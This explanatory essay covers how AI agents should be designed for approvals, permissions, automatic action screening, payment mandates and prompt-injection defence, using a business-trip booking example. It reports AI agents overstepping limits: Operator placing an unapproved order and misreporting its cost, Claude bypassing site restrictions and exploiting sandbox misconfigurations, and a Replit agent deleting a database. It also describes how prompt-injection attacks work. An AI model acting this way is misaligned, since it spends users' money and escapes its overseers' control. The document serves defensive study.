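An agent may need to ask because the instruction is unclear or because the action is risky. Suppose the sales manager wants to be home on Wednesday evening and the cheapest flight lands at 11 p.m. Only she can say whether that counts as evening, so the agent should ask her before it chooses a fare. Buying the ticket is risky even if her instruction is clear, because the agent may have picked the wrong date. The purchase needs an approval, a pause in which the user must agree before the agent takes a particular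 action. The pause should come right before the agent pays, when the flight, date and price are fixed.

An agent asks a clarifying question only if the model detects that something is missing. A fixed rule in the scaffold can require the agent to pause for approval, for example before it changes more than one calendar entry, and the rule works even when the model is confident and wrong. Lindy's agent had a clear instruction, so only a request for approval would have helped.

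Agents now ask a fair number of questions unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautioned that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

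### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Designers had to decide when software should ask the user long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had just opened and could fill in a calendar appointment from it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

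Say the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The expected utilities are then

- going ahead: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- asking: 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p
- doing nothing: 0.4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

The program should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, go ahead when it is above about 0.89, and ask in between. An unwanted pop-up does more harm to someone deep in other work, so the program should then be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, so it should then act when it is less sure. LookOut's users could set the values themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

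Horvitz also designed LookOut to be less of a nuisance. If it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the right week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and disappeared. He timed how long people spent on a message before they were ready to schedule, and had LookOut wait longer when the message was longer.

The user of an AI agent has already asked for something, so the choice is usually between going ahead and asking first. Let p now be the probability that the planned action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of asking, and q the chance that the user notices an error when asked. Going ahead has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, and the errors that the user misses still cost (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Asking is therefore better when

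(1 − p)qL > c

Suppose the trip assistant is right 95% of the time, and answering a question takes about a minute of the user's time, worth $0.50 at $30 an hour. On a later trip, the sales manager needs a non-refundable $600 flight. If she notices every error, asking saves an average of 0.05 × $600 = $30, so the agent should ask. If an error in a draft email costs $1 to fix, asking about the draft saves an average of only $0.05, so the agent should write it without asking.

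People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, which lowers q. The table gives the value of asking after subtracting the $0.50, and includes a $50 restaurant deposit as a middle case.

| Chance that the user notices an error | $600 flight | $50 deposit | $1 error in a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29.50 | $2.00 | −$0.45 |
| 0.5 | $14.50 | $0.75 | −$0.48 |
| 0.1 | $2.50 | −$0.25 | −$0.50 |

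At q = 0.1, asking the user to approve the flight is still worth the interruption, but nine out of ten wrong tickets get through, at an average cost of $27 per trip. Asking the user to approve the deposit is no longer worth it.

The formula also omits the effect that each question can have on how carefully the user reads the next one. If needless questions about drafts lower the chance that she notices a wrong flight from 0.5 to 0.4, they cost another $3 per trip (0.05 × 0.1 × $600), on top of the time she spends answering them.

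### Estimating whether the action is right

The simplest way to estimate how likely an action is to be right is to have the model state its confidence. But Rabanser and colleagues found that, on open-ended questions, newer models were no better than earlier ones at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. An agent that does this badly will ask the user about the wrong actions, even if it asks about the right number of them.

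Another method is to have the model plan the same step several times and count how often the plans agree. If four out of five plans choose the same flight, the agent might put p at about 0.8. This takes five model calls instead of one, and it cannot detect a mistake that all the plans share. If the calendar entry is in the wrong time zone, the agent may choose the same unsuitable flight five times.

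The designer can also correct the figures using past results. LookOut's estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from what the user did next. For the trip assistant, suppose the model gave each of 200 past actions a 95% chance of being right, and a careful check finds that 24 were wrong. The true chance for such actions is 88%. If a mistake costs $8, the expected loss is $0.96 instead of $0.40, so it is now worth spending $0.50 on a question.

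The check must involve actually reviewing the actions, because approvals alone are misleading. If users notice only one error in ten, they will correct only two or three of those 24 wrong actions, and the agent will look almost 99% reliable. Lindy reused approved actions as examples, so a user who approved one without reading it could also have taught the agent a mistake.

The agent hardly needs to estimate p for very costly actions. If the user is perfectly attentive, the formula requires asking about the $600 flight unless p is above 99.9%, and nobody could justify that much confidence in a current agent. A designer can therefore require approval for every non-refundable purchase. For the $1 draft, the agent should ask only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. The estimate matters mainly for actions between these extremes.

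### Imbue's plan and Lindy's drafts

Imbue wanted its agents to judge their own confidence and seek guidance when it was low. Kanjun Qiu told Latent Space that an agent should ask questions in higher-risk situations but not all the time, and gave the example of an agent checking how certain it was about a flight before booking it.

Another of Imbue's examples was a party invitation copied to thousands of addresses. An agent that asks only when it is unsure might send it anyway, since the user did ask for an invitation and the text may be fine. The risk comes from the number of recipients, which ordinary code can count. Requiring approval for more than, say, 50 recipients would catch the mistake however confident the model was. Imbue's plan was sensible, but in 2023 nobody outside the company could test how well its models judged such cases.

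Lindy made email replies easier to approve by saving them as drafts. In *The Age of the Agent*, Crivello (2023) described opening Gmail each morning to find them waiting. The user can review the drafts at any time and has to open them anyway to send them, so c is close to zero. Lindy could also avoid repeating a question by saving the answer. When it called an invitation "Meeting with Flo", which didn't distinguish it from the other meetings in Crivello's own calendar, he told it to use both people's names. It renamed the meeting and saved the preference for later ones.

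In the same talk, Crivello described a mistake that an approval step would not have caught. He had Lindy email him an interesting new word every morning, and he began using them. One day it sent "pulchrivity", supposedly a term for wandering through a conversation. He looked it up and found that neither it nor any of the earlier words existed. He had read every email, but he could not recognise an error in something he didn't know. The sales manager will have the same difficulty if an approval request shows an airport code she has never seen.

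### From Auto-GPT to Operator

Auto-GPT normally showed its next command and waited for the user to approve it. In continuous mode, it ran commands without approval. Neither mode depended on what a command would do, so a web search needed the same approval as overwriting a file. At $0.50 each, 40 approvals would cost $20, most of the $25 in time that a successful booking was assumed to save. Users therefore had a strong reason to switch to continuous mode, which also removed the few approvals that mattered.

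In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to subscribers on its $200 plan. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tried the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists five that were hard to reverse or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and got an item wrong in a food order.

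OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask for confirmation before an action with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. The model refused some tasks outright, such as bank transfers. On email and certain other sites, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI tested the confirmations on 607 tasks and found that the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Later versions did about as well:

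| Agent or model | Date | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | not given |
| Operator, running on o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The figures for the o3 version come from OpenAI (2025), and those in the last two rows come from its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The tests changed over time, so differences of a point or two mean little. For example, the o3 version scored 92.1%, not 94%, when OpenAI retested it alongside ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also said that the 91% was too low because of faults in the test. Still, the general rate does not appear to have improved much over 18 months.

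An agent can also reach a high rate by asking about everything, so a good test has to count needless questions too. OpenAI counted them for GPT-5.4 Thinking and classed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a form of deceptive behaviour that it had seen in an earlier model.

OpenAI estimated that Operator's safeguards, mainly the confirmations, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which seems too high. If the agent asks 92% of the time, confirmations can remove 90% of the risk only if users notice about 98% of the errors they are asked to confirm (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). If users notice half of them, the reduction is 46%.

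Sometimes the agent did not ask for confirmation. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart, where he had logged in and had a credit card on file. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got a notification on his phone that he had bought a dozen eggs. Operator had placed the order without asking him. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the price as $19.68.

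OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements. The safeguard was weak because it relied on the same model that was making the mistake to ask for confirmation. A scaffold can hold back every call to `book_flight` until the user agrees, but it is harder to program it to detect which click on a screen will spend money. It could instead block saved cards and have the user enter the payment details, but this would add another interruption. Fowler already considered Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations.

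OpenAI has since made the rules easier to change by letting developers using GPT-5.6 write their own confirmation policy for an agent, alongside OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions. The developer's policy works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the newer model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

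### What users do with approvals

Coding agents provide the best evidence of how people respond to approval prompts, because programmers see so many of them. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

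A high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably fine. But many users had also bypassed the prompts. About half of command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

Anthropic tested people's attention to approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

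At those rates, an approval for the $600 flight would save an average of $5.10 early on and $1.50 later, out of a possible $30. Approvals may well save more on real travel bookings, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and a wrong date on a ticket is easier to spot than a harmful line of code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it had a product to promote as a replacement for approvals. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate for Operator, which holds only if users are almost perfectly attentive.

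Users change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

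Anthropic interpreted this as a change of method: new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two averages do not show that the same people both let the agent work and interrupt it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as the company acknowledged. Stepping in also works better for code, which people can test and correct before release, than for a ticket the agent has already bought.

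### Plans, risk groups and automatic screening

Instead of prompting the user constantly, an agent can ask once about its whole plan. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the difference must be that people have more opinions about plans than about single commands, but the higher rate also suggests that they read the plans.

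For the business trip, the plan might list the flights, the fare, the card and the expense report on one screen. The scaffold should then prevent the agent from departing from that plan. If the plan gives a fare of $420 and the checkout page shows $448, the agent has to stop and ask again, because the sales manager never agreed to $448.

Another approach is to group actions by how much harm they can do. Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead without a check because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead because the user can review and reverse them. Everything else, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project, needs a check. This method uses a rough value of L instead of calculating L for each action.

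Grouping actions by whether they can be undone can remove most of the prompts. When Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions by agents running on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt the user about once every three 40-step runs. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, though, and other kinds of agents may need to ask more often. An agent that books travel, for example, makes at least one purchase in every successful run.

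In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a second model checks the actions in the last group before they happen. It decides on one action at a time and can block it, unlike a monitor that reviews a whole run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the second model to make a bad decision.

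The screen works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking and would stop 8.5% of harmless actions on its own. When it flags an action, the model reasons through the case more carefully, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. This second stage also lets through more bad actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

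A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt instead of a question to the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Lindy made the same kind of mistake when it treated permission to lengthen one meeting as permission to lengthen twelve. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the screen's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

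The screen still did far better than the hired testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, while keeping all the interruptions. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

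Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that screening is better than having people constantly click "OK". He also pointed out that screening would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps.

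OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar screen called Auto-review. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Tenten, a vendor's blog, it reduced unintended behaviour on a computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% with GPT-6 Astra. If these figures are right, the newer model did better without the screen than the older one did with it.

### Approvals for the business trip

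Automatic screening can check whether the sales manager asked for a flight to Chicago, but not whether she would mind leaving at six in the morning. She should therefore still approve the purchase herself, along with the final expense report, which goes to her employer in her name. The agent can do the other ten steps in the original list without asking, because they change nothing or are easy to reverse. Approving two steps costs $1 of her time, compared with $6 for all twelve.

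The approval screen should show facts the scaffold read from the checkout page, not the model's description of them. Operator's report of $19.68 for the eggs shows why. The screen should put any differences from her instruction first: the total is $448, including $28 for insurance she did not request, and the ticket is non-refundable. If she doesn't answer, the agent should hold the seat if the airline allows it, and then stop. It should never treat silence as a yes, even if the fare is about to expire.

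The designer can measure q the same way Anthropic did, by showing test users some approval requests with a wrong date or price and making sure no purchase follows. If the users catch 20 out of 50 errors, q is 0.4, and the approval for the $600 flight saves an average of $12. A clearer screen that raised q to 0.8 would save another $12 per trip without asking the user more questions.

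## Limiting what the agent can do and whose instructions it follows

An approval request protects the sales manager only if she reads it. A permission is a standing rule on which data and accounts the agent can use and which actions it can take. It works even when nobody is paying attention, as long as something other than the model enforces it. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing, but it still had the access needed to delete his database. Training makes a harmful action unlikely, as AI Productivity noted in an account of Anthropic's engineering, but technical containment can make it impossible.

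Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give each program only the access its task requires. This is harder to do for an agent than for ordinary software, because people want agents partly for requests that nobody planned for, and each permission the designer withholds prevents the agent from handling some of those requests.

### From missing tools to time limits

The strongest limit is to leave an action out. If the scaffold offers no command for deleting email, the agent has no direct way to delete any, however badly it misunderstands the user. But the agent also loses every task that depends on the missing action, so a trip assistant without a booking function can only search for flights. The limit also fails if another tool can do the same job. Auto-GPT, for example, had no command for filling in forms, but it could have written a program to do so.

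Read-only access, like that of OpenAI's first browser for ChatGPT, lets the agent look at things but not change them. This prevents unwanted purchases and deletions, but the agent can still leak what it has read if it has some other way to send it out. Read-only access also leaves the user to finish many jobs herself.

A designer can also give the agent an account that covers only one task. Many services support OAuth, a standard that lets a service give a program a token, which grants certain permissions and which the user can revoke without changing her password. But the available permissions are often broad. A token for reading Gmail opens the whole mailbox, including any password-reset messages. The sales manager could have travel receipts sent to a separate mailbox and give the agent access only to that, but the agent then couldn't look up her frequent-flyer number in an old email. An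 agent that works in her own browser can use every account she is logged in to, so a separate browser profile, logged in only to the travel site, is safer.

A spending cap limits the loss from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely. MultiOn's planned wallet of perhaps $1,000 would have let an agent buy two $420 tickets by mistake. A card number that works once, for up to $500, would block the second purchase, though it would still pay for a ticket on the wrong day. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the agent spends everything it can. The average loss per trip would be $10 with an ordinary company card that has a $10,000 limit, and $0.50 with the $500 card. But the single-use card would also refuse a legitimate $35 bag fee that the airline charged later.

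A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps the agent's actions from reaching other systems. It would have protected Anurag Gupta's files from Gemini CLI, and it may be the most useful limit for a coding agent. It is less useful for an agent that books travel, which has to act on outside systems, because a ticket bought from inside a sandbox still costs the user money. A sandboxed agent also can't use the files on the user's computer unless somebody copies them in.

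Sandboxes also need careful setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a review of the company's recent internal tests. The review found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden resources. It did find that staff had made mistakes in configuring sandboxes and that models had used those mistakes, though without compromising any outside system.

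Time limits are the weakest protection. If the agent's access expires after two hours, a stuck run or a stolen token can do no further harm, but the agent can make a bad purchase in seconds. A short limit also means the sales manager has to grant access again when the airline sends its receipt the next morning.

### Permissions for the business trip

| Resource | The agent can | The agent cannot | What this costs the user |
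|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read entries for the travel dates and add new ones | Change or delete entries, or invite guests | She moves any conflicting meetings herself |
| Email | Read a separate mailbox for receipts | Read her main inbox or send anything | She tells the client when she will arrive |
| Travel site | Search freely, and make one booking once she approves it | Change or cancel a booking | She handles changes of plan |
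| Company card | Make one charge of up to $500 within 24 hours | Make a second charge | She pays later fees herself |
| Expense software | Fill in a draft and attach the receipt | Submit a report or open anyone else's | She submits the report |
| Other websites | Open a short list of airline sites | Open anything else | She may miss a cheaper fare |
| Files and programs | Work in a sandbox that the scaffold empties after each run | Reach her computer | She uploads any document it needs |

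The reliability of each limit in the table depends on what enforces it. The bank enforces the limit on the card, and the expense software can enforce the rule about drafts if the agent's account has no right to submit. The list of websites probably depends on the scaffold, so a bug there could remove that limit. When there is a choice, it is better for the outside service to enforce a limit, because the limit still holds if the scaffold fails.

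### Testing agents that have too much access

Measuring how much harm an agent with too many permissions would do is difficult, because a test with a real bank account could lose real money. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. Their system, ToolEmu, gives GPT-4 a description of a tool and the agent's request, and GPT-4 writes a reply that the tool might have sent. This lets researchers test harmful actions, such as emptying an account, without building a working bank or email service. A second instance of GPT-4 then reads the log and judges whether the agent did something risky.

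"Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox" (2023) describes 144 test cases for 36 sets of tools, including banking, email and a command line. The instructions often left out something important, so the safe response was to check first or hold back. Even the safest agent, which ran on GPT-4 with safety requirements in its prompt, failed in 23.9% of cases.

Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be failures in the real world. If the same share applied to the safest agent, its failure rate would fall to about 16%, although the automatic judge may have missed other failures. Ruan and colleagues also deliberately chose risky cases, so an agent would fail less often on ordinary errands. Still, a 16% failure rate on risky requests would make it unwise to give an agent full access to a bank account.

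The Auto-GPT project tested restraint more directly. To pass some tasks in its 2023 contest for agents, an agent had to refuse to delete large numbers of files. These tasks are useful because most benchmarks reward an agent only for doing what it was told. But an agent that refuses everything would also pass, so a tester needs matching tasks in which the user wants the files deleted. A good score also doesn't remove the need to limit the agent's permissions, because an agent that refuses 95% of the time still deletes the files once in 20 requests. An agent that can only move files to a holding folder can't delete them.

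### Showing a shop or bank what the user authorised

A spending cap limits the sales manager's losses, but the airline and the bank still don't know whether she wanted this particular ticket. To them, a purchase by her agent may look the same as one by a thief with her card number. In 2025 payment and technology companies began to publish schemes for telling the two apart.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. Under the protocol, the user adds a digital signature to a record called a mandate. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, that anyone can check, and that stops matching if someone alters the record. If the user is there to approve the purchase, she signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price. If the agent will buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand,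 which sets out what it may buy and on what conditions. The bank and card network receive a separate payment mandate showing that an agent took part.

On the business trip, the type of mandate can determine whether the travel site may add $28 of insurance to the $420 fare. A cart mandate for $420 does not cover the $448 total, so the purchase should fail. An intent mandate for "a return flight to Chicago, at most $500" might well allow it. The signature proves what the sales manager agreed to, but not that the purchase suits her. If she signs a mandate with the wrong date, she may find the charge harder to dispute.

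Other schemes restrict the means of payment. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets an agent pay with a token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time, much like the single-use card. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish agents Visa recognises from unknown programs. In January 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the steps from finding a product to paying for it and works with the mandates.

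All of these schemes need a trustworthy way for the user to set the terms. If the agent writes the summary that she signs, she also signs any errors in it. The terms should therefore come from the shop's own data, as on the approval screen, rather than from the model.

### When a model works around a limit

An agent may respond to a limit by looking for another way to finish the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In some, it used a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. In others, it got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, or around limits on its own tool for fetching pages.

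Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description. The form was open to the public, so there was no reason for the website to block the submission. A read-only browser would have prevented it.

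The cases in which Claude got around a restriction are the most relevant to a designer. An agent should usually persist, for example by trying another website when one fails, but a refusal can look much like a fault. "Access denied" and "page not available" can both keep an agent from finishing a task, and training that rewards finished tasks may well encourage a model to get past either one. The scaffold can at least make its own refusals unmistakable, with messages stating that the action is forbidden and that the model should stop and report back.

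Anthropic had already built an automatic check that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, which lets a blocked agent try something safer. Ending the task makes sense when the agent is testing its boundaries, because the designer wants to prevent another attempt.

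After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In effect, the company adopted the strongest kind of limit, which is to remove the action. Its tests will be safer but less realistic, since a copy of the web lacks many of the real one's oddities.

### Instructions from strangers

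Besides making mistakes while trying to do what its user asked, an agent can end up following someone else's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. If a page of flight results contains an instruction for AI assistants to choose the most expensive fare, the agent might choose it.

This happens because the scaffold joins the user's request, the standing instructions and the contents of the web page into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should come next. Labels can mark where the web page begins, but they are also text, and the model may not give them the intended weight.

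Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a website's form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate the two inside a language model.

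Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, brought the danger to wide notice in the same months as the first agents appeared. They pointed out that once a model reads web pages and emails, a stranger without access to it can influence it by leaving text where it will look. Most people had previously thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built themselves. They compared reading an untrusted page to running a program of unknown origin. The possible results included stolen data, fraud and false summaries, and they expected the risk to grow as systems such as Auto-GPT acted with less supervision.

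ChatGPT's plugins were a concrete example of the problem, because they let one conversation both read the web and use a person's accounts. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page opened through one plugin could lead ChatGPT to fetch the user's email through another, even though both plugins were working as intended.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) used the security term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing authority it properly holds. A password doesn't prevent this, because the agent has already logged in and its requests to an email service, for example, come from the right account.

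### Why filtering is weak on its own

Using another program to find and remove hostile text is difficult. A filter for SQL commands can look for particular symbols, but a request in ordinary language can be worded in endless ways, and many innocent pages contain instructions, such as "enter your passport number" on an airline's website. Greshake and colleagues thought the filters of 2023 were probably brittle, and some systems didn't apply them to retrieved pages at all.

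Unlike accidental errors, attackers can also keep searching for the cases that a filter misses. If a filter catches 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 different attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Willison (2025) argued for this reason in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security.

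Later research supports his pessimism. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discussed *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. Attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for many of them were close to zero. A defence that does well against a fixed list of old attacks may stop few others.

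Collecting more examples of attacks doesn't necessarily make agents safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A red team, the people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses, can produce thousands of examples that are all the same attack, so a company that measures its progress by the number of attacks collected could be misled.

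Filters are still worth having as one layer of defence among several. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a detection service with "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily. These measures make attacks harder but do not limit what a successful one can do, which depends on the agent's permissions and how its parts are connected.

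### Separating the reader from the actor

In April 2023 Willison proposed an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them under labels. To enter the fare in the expense report, the assistant would work like this:

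1. The privileged model asks for the latest message in the receipts mailbox. The controller fetches it, stores it as `RECEIPT` and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the total in `RECEIPT`.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and answers "420". The controller checks that this is a number no greater than 500 and stores it as `TOTAL`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to put `TOTAL` in the draft report.

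If the receipt contains an instruction to forward her email, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding email. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so it can't follow it.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The assistant also has to show some of that text to the user, who may believe a false message in it. He still preferred this solution to asking the user to approve every action.

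Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. The quarantined model cannot choose the action, but it can supply a false detail for it. In the example above, a malicious receipt might cause the model to report $480 instead of $420. A wrong email address would be worse, since the agent could send a private document to a stranger.

Their system, CaMeL, keeps Willison's two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program. Suppose the sales manager allows the agent to send email after all, and asks it to tell the client when she lands:

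```
invite = get_event("client meeting")
address = ask_reader("Find the client's email address", invite)
send_email(to=address, body=arrival_time)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It marks `address` as untrusted because the value came from `invite`, which somebody outside the company may have written. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the user has already approved the address. If not, the agent has to ask. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, so it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

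This design also has a privacy benefit. Finding an address in an email is easier than planning a task, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the larger model would never see the email.

However, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are strict, users will have to approve many harmless actions and will pay less attention to each request as a result. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admitted that he had trouble thinking through such policies himself. The program is also hard to write in advance when the next step depends on what a page says, as it often does when an agent compares unfamiliar travel sites. CaMeL is therefore better suited to the expense report than to an open-ended search for a hotel.

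*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes the same idea further, arguing that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. It says general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, and recommends agents with narrower jobs. If that is right, the all-purpose assistant that Lindy and HyperWrite promised in 2023 is the hardest kind to secure.

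### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A simpler rule is to check whether an agent combines three abilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": accessing private data, reading text from untrusted sources and communicating with the outside. If it has all three, a stranger's text can cause it to send out the user's data. Removing any one of them should prevent that theft, whatever the model does. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in November 2025, is similar but also counts actions that change something, such as a purchase. An agent that needs all three abilities should not work without supervision.

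Well-known products have broken the rule. Archestra, a company that sells protection for agents, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Notion AI and connections to GitHub and WhatsApp among those found vulnerable. The Copilot flaw, known as EchoLeak, could expose data without the user doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

Browser agents tend to have all three abilities from the start. Since 1995 browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes how University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text on one page could lead the agent to read another site's data on that page's behalf. The same-origin policy was still in place, but it didn't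 prevent this because the agent had legitimate access to both sites.

The trip assistant would have all three abilities too if one agent did the whole job. The designer can split it into parts that each lack one:

| Part | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Almost none: only cities, dates and budget | Yes | Yes |
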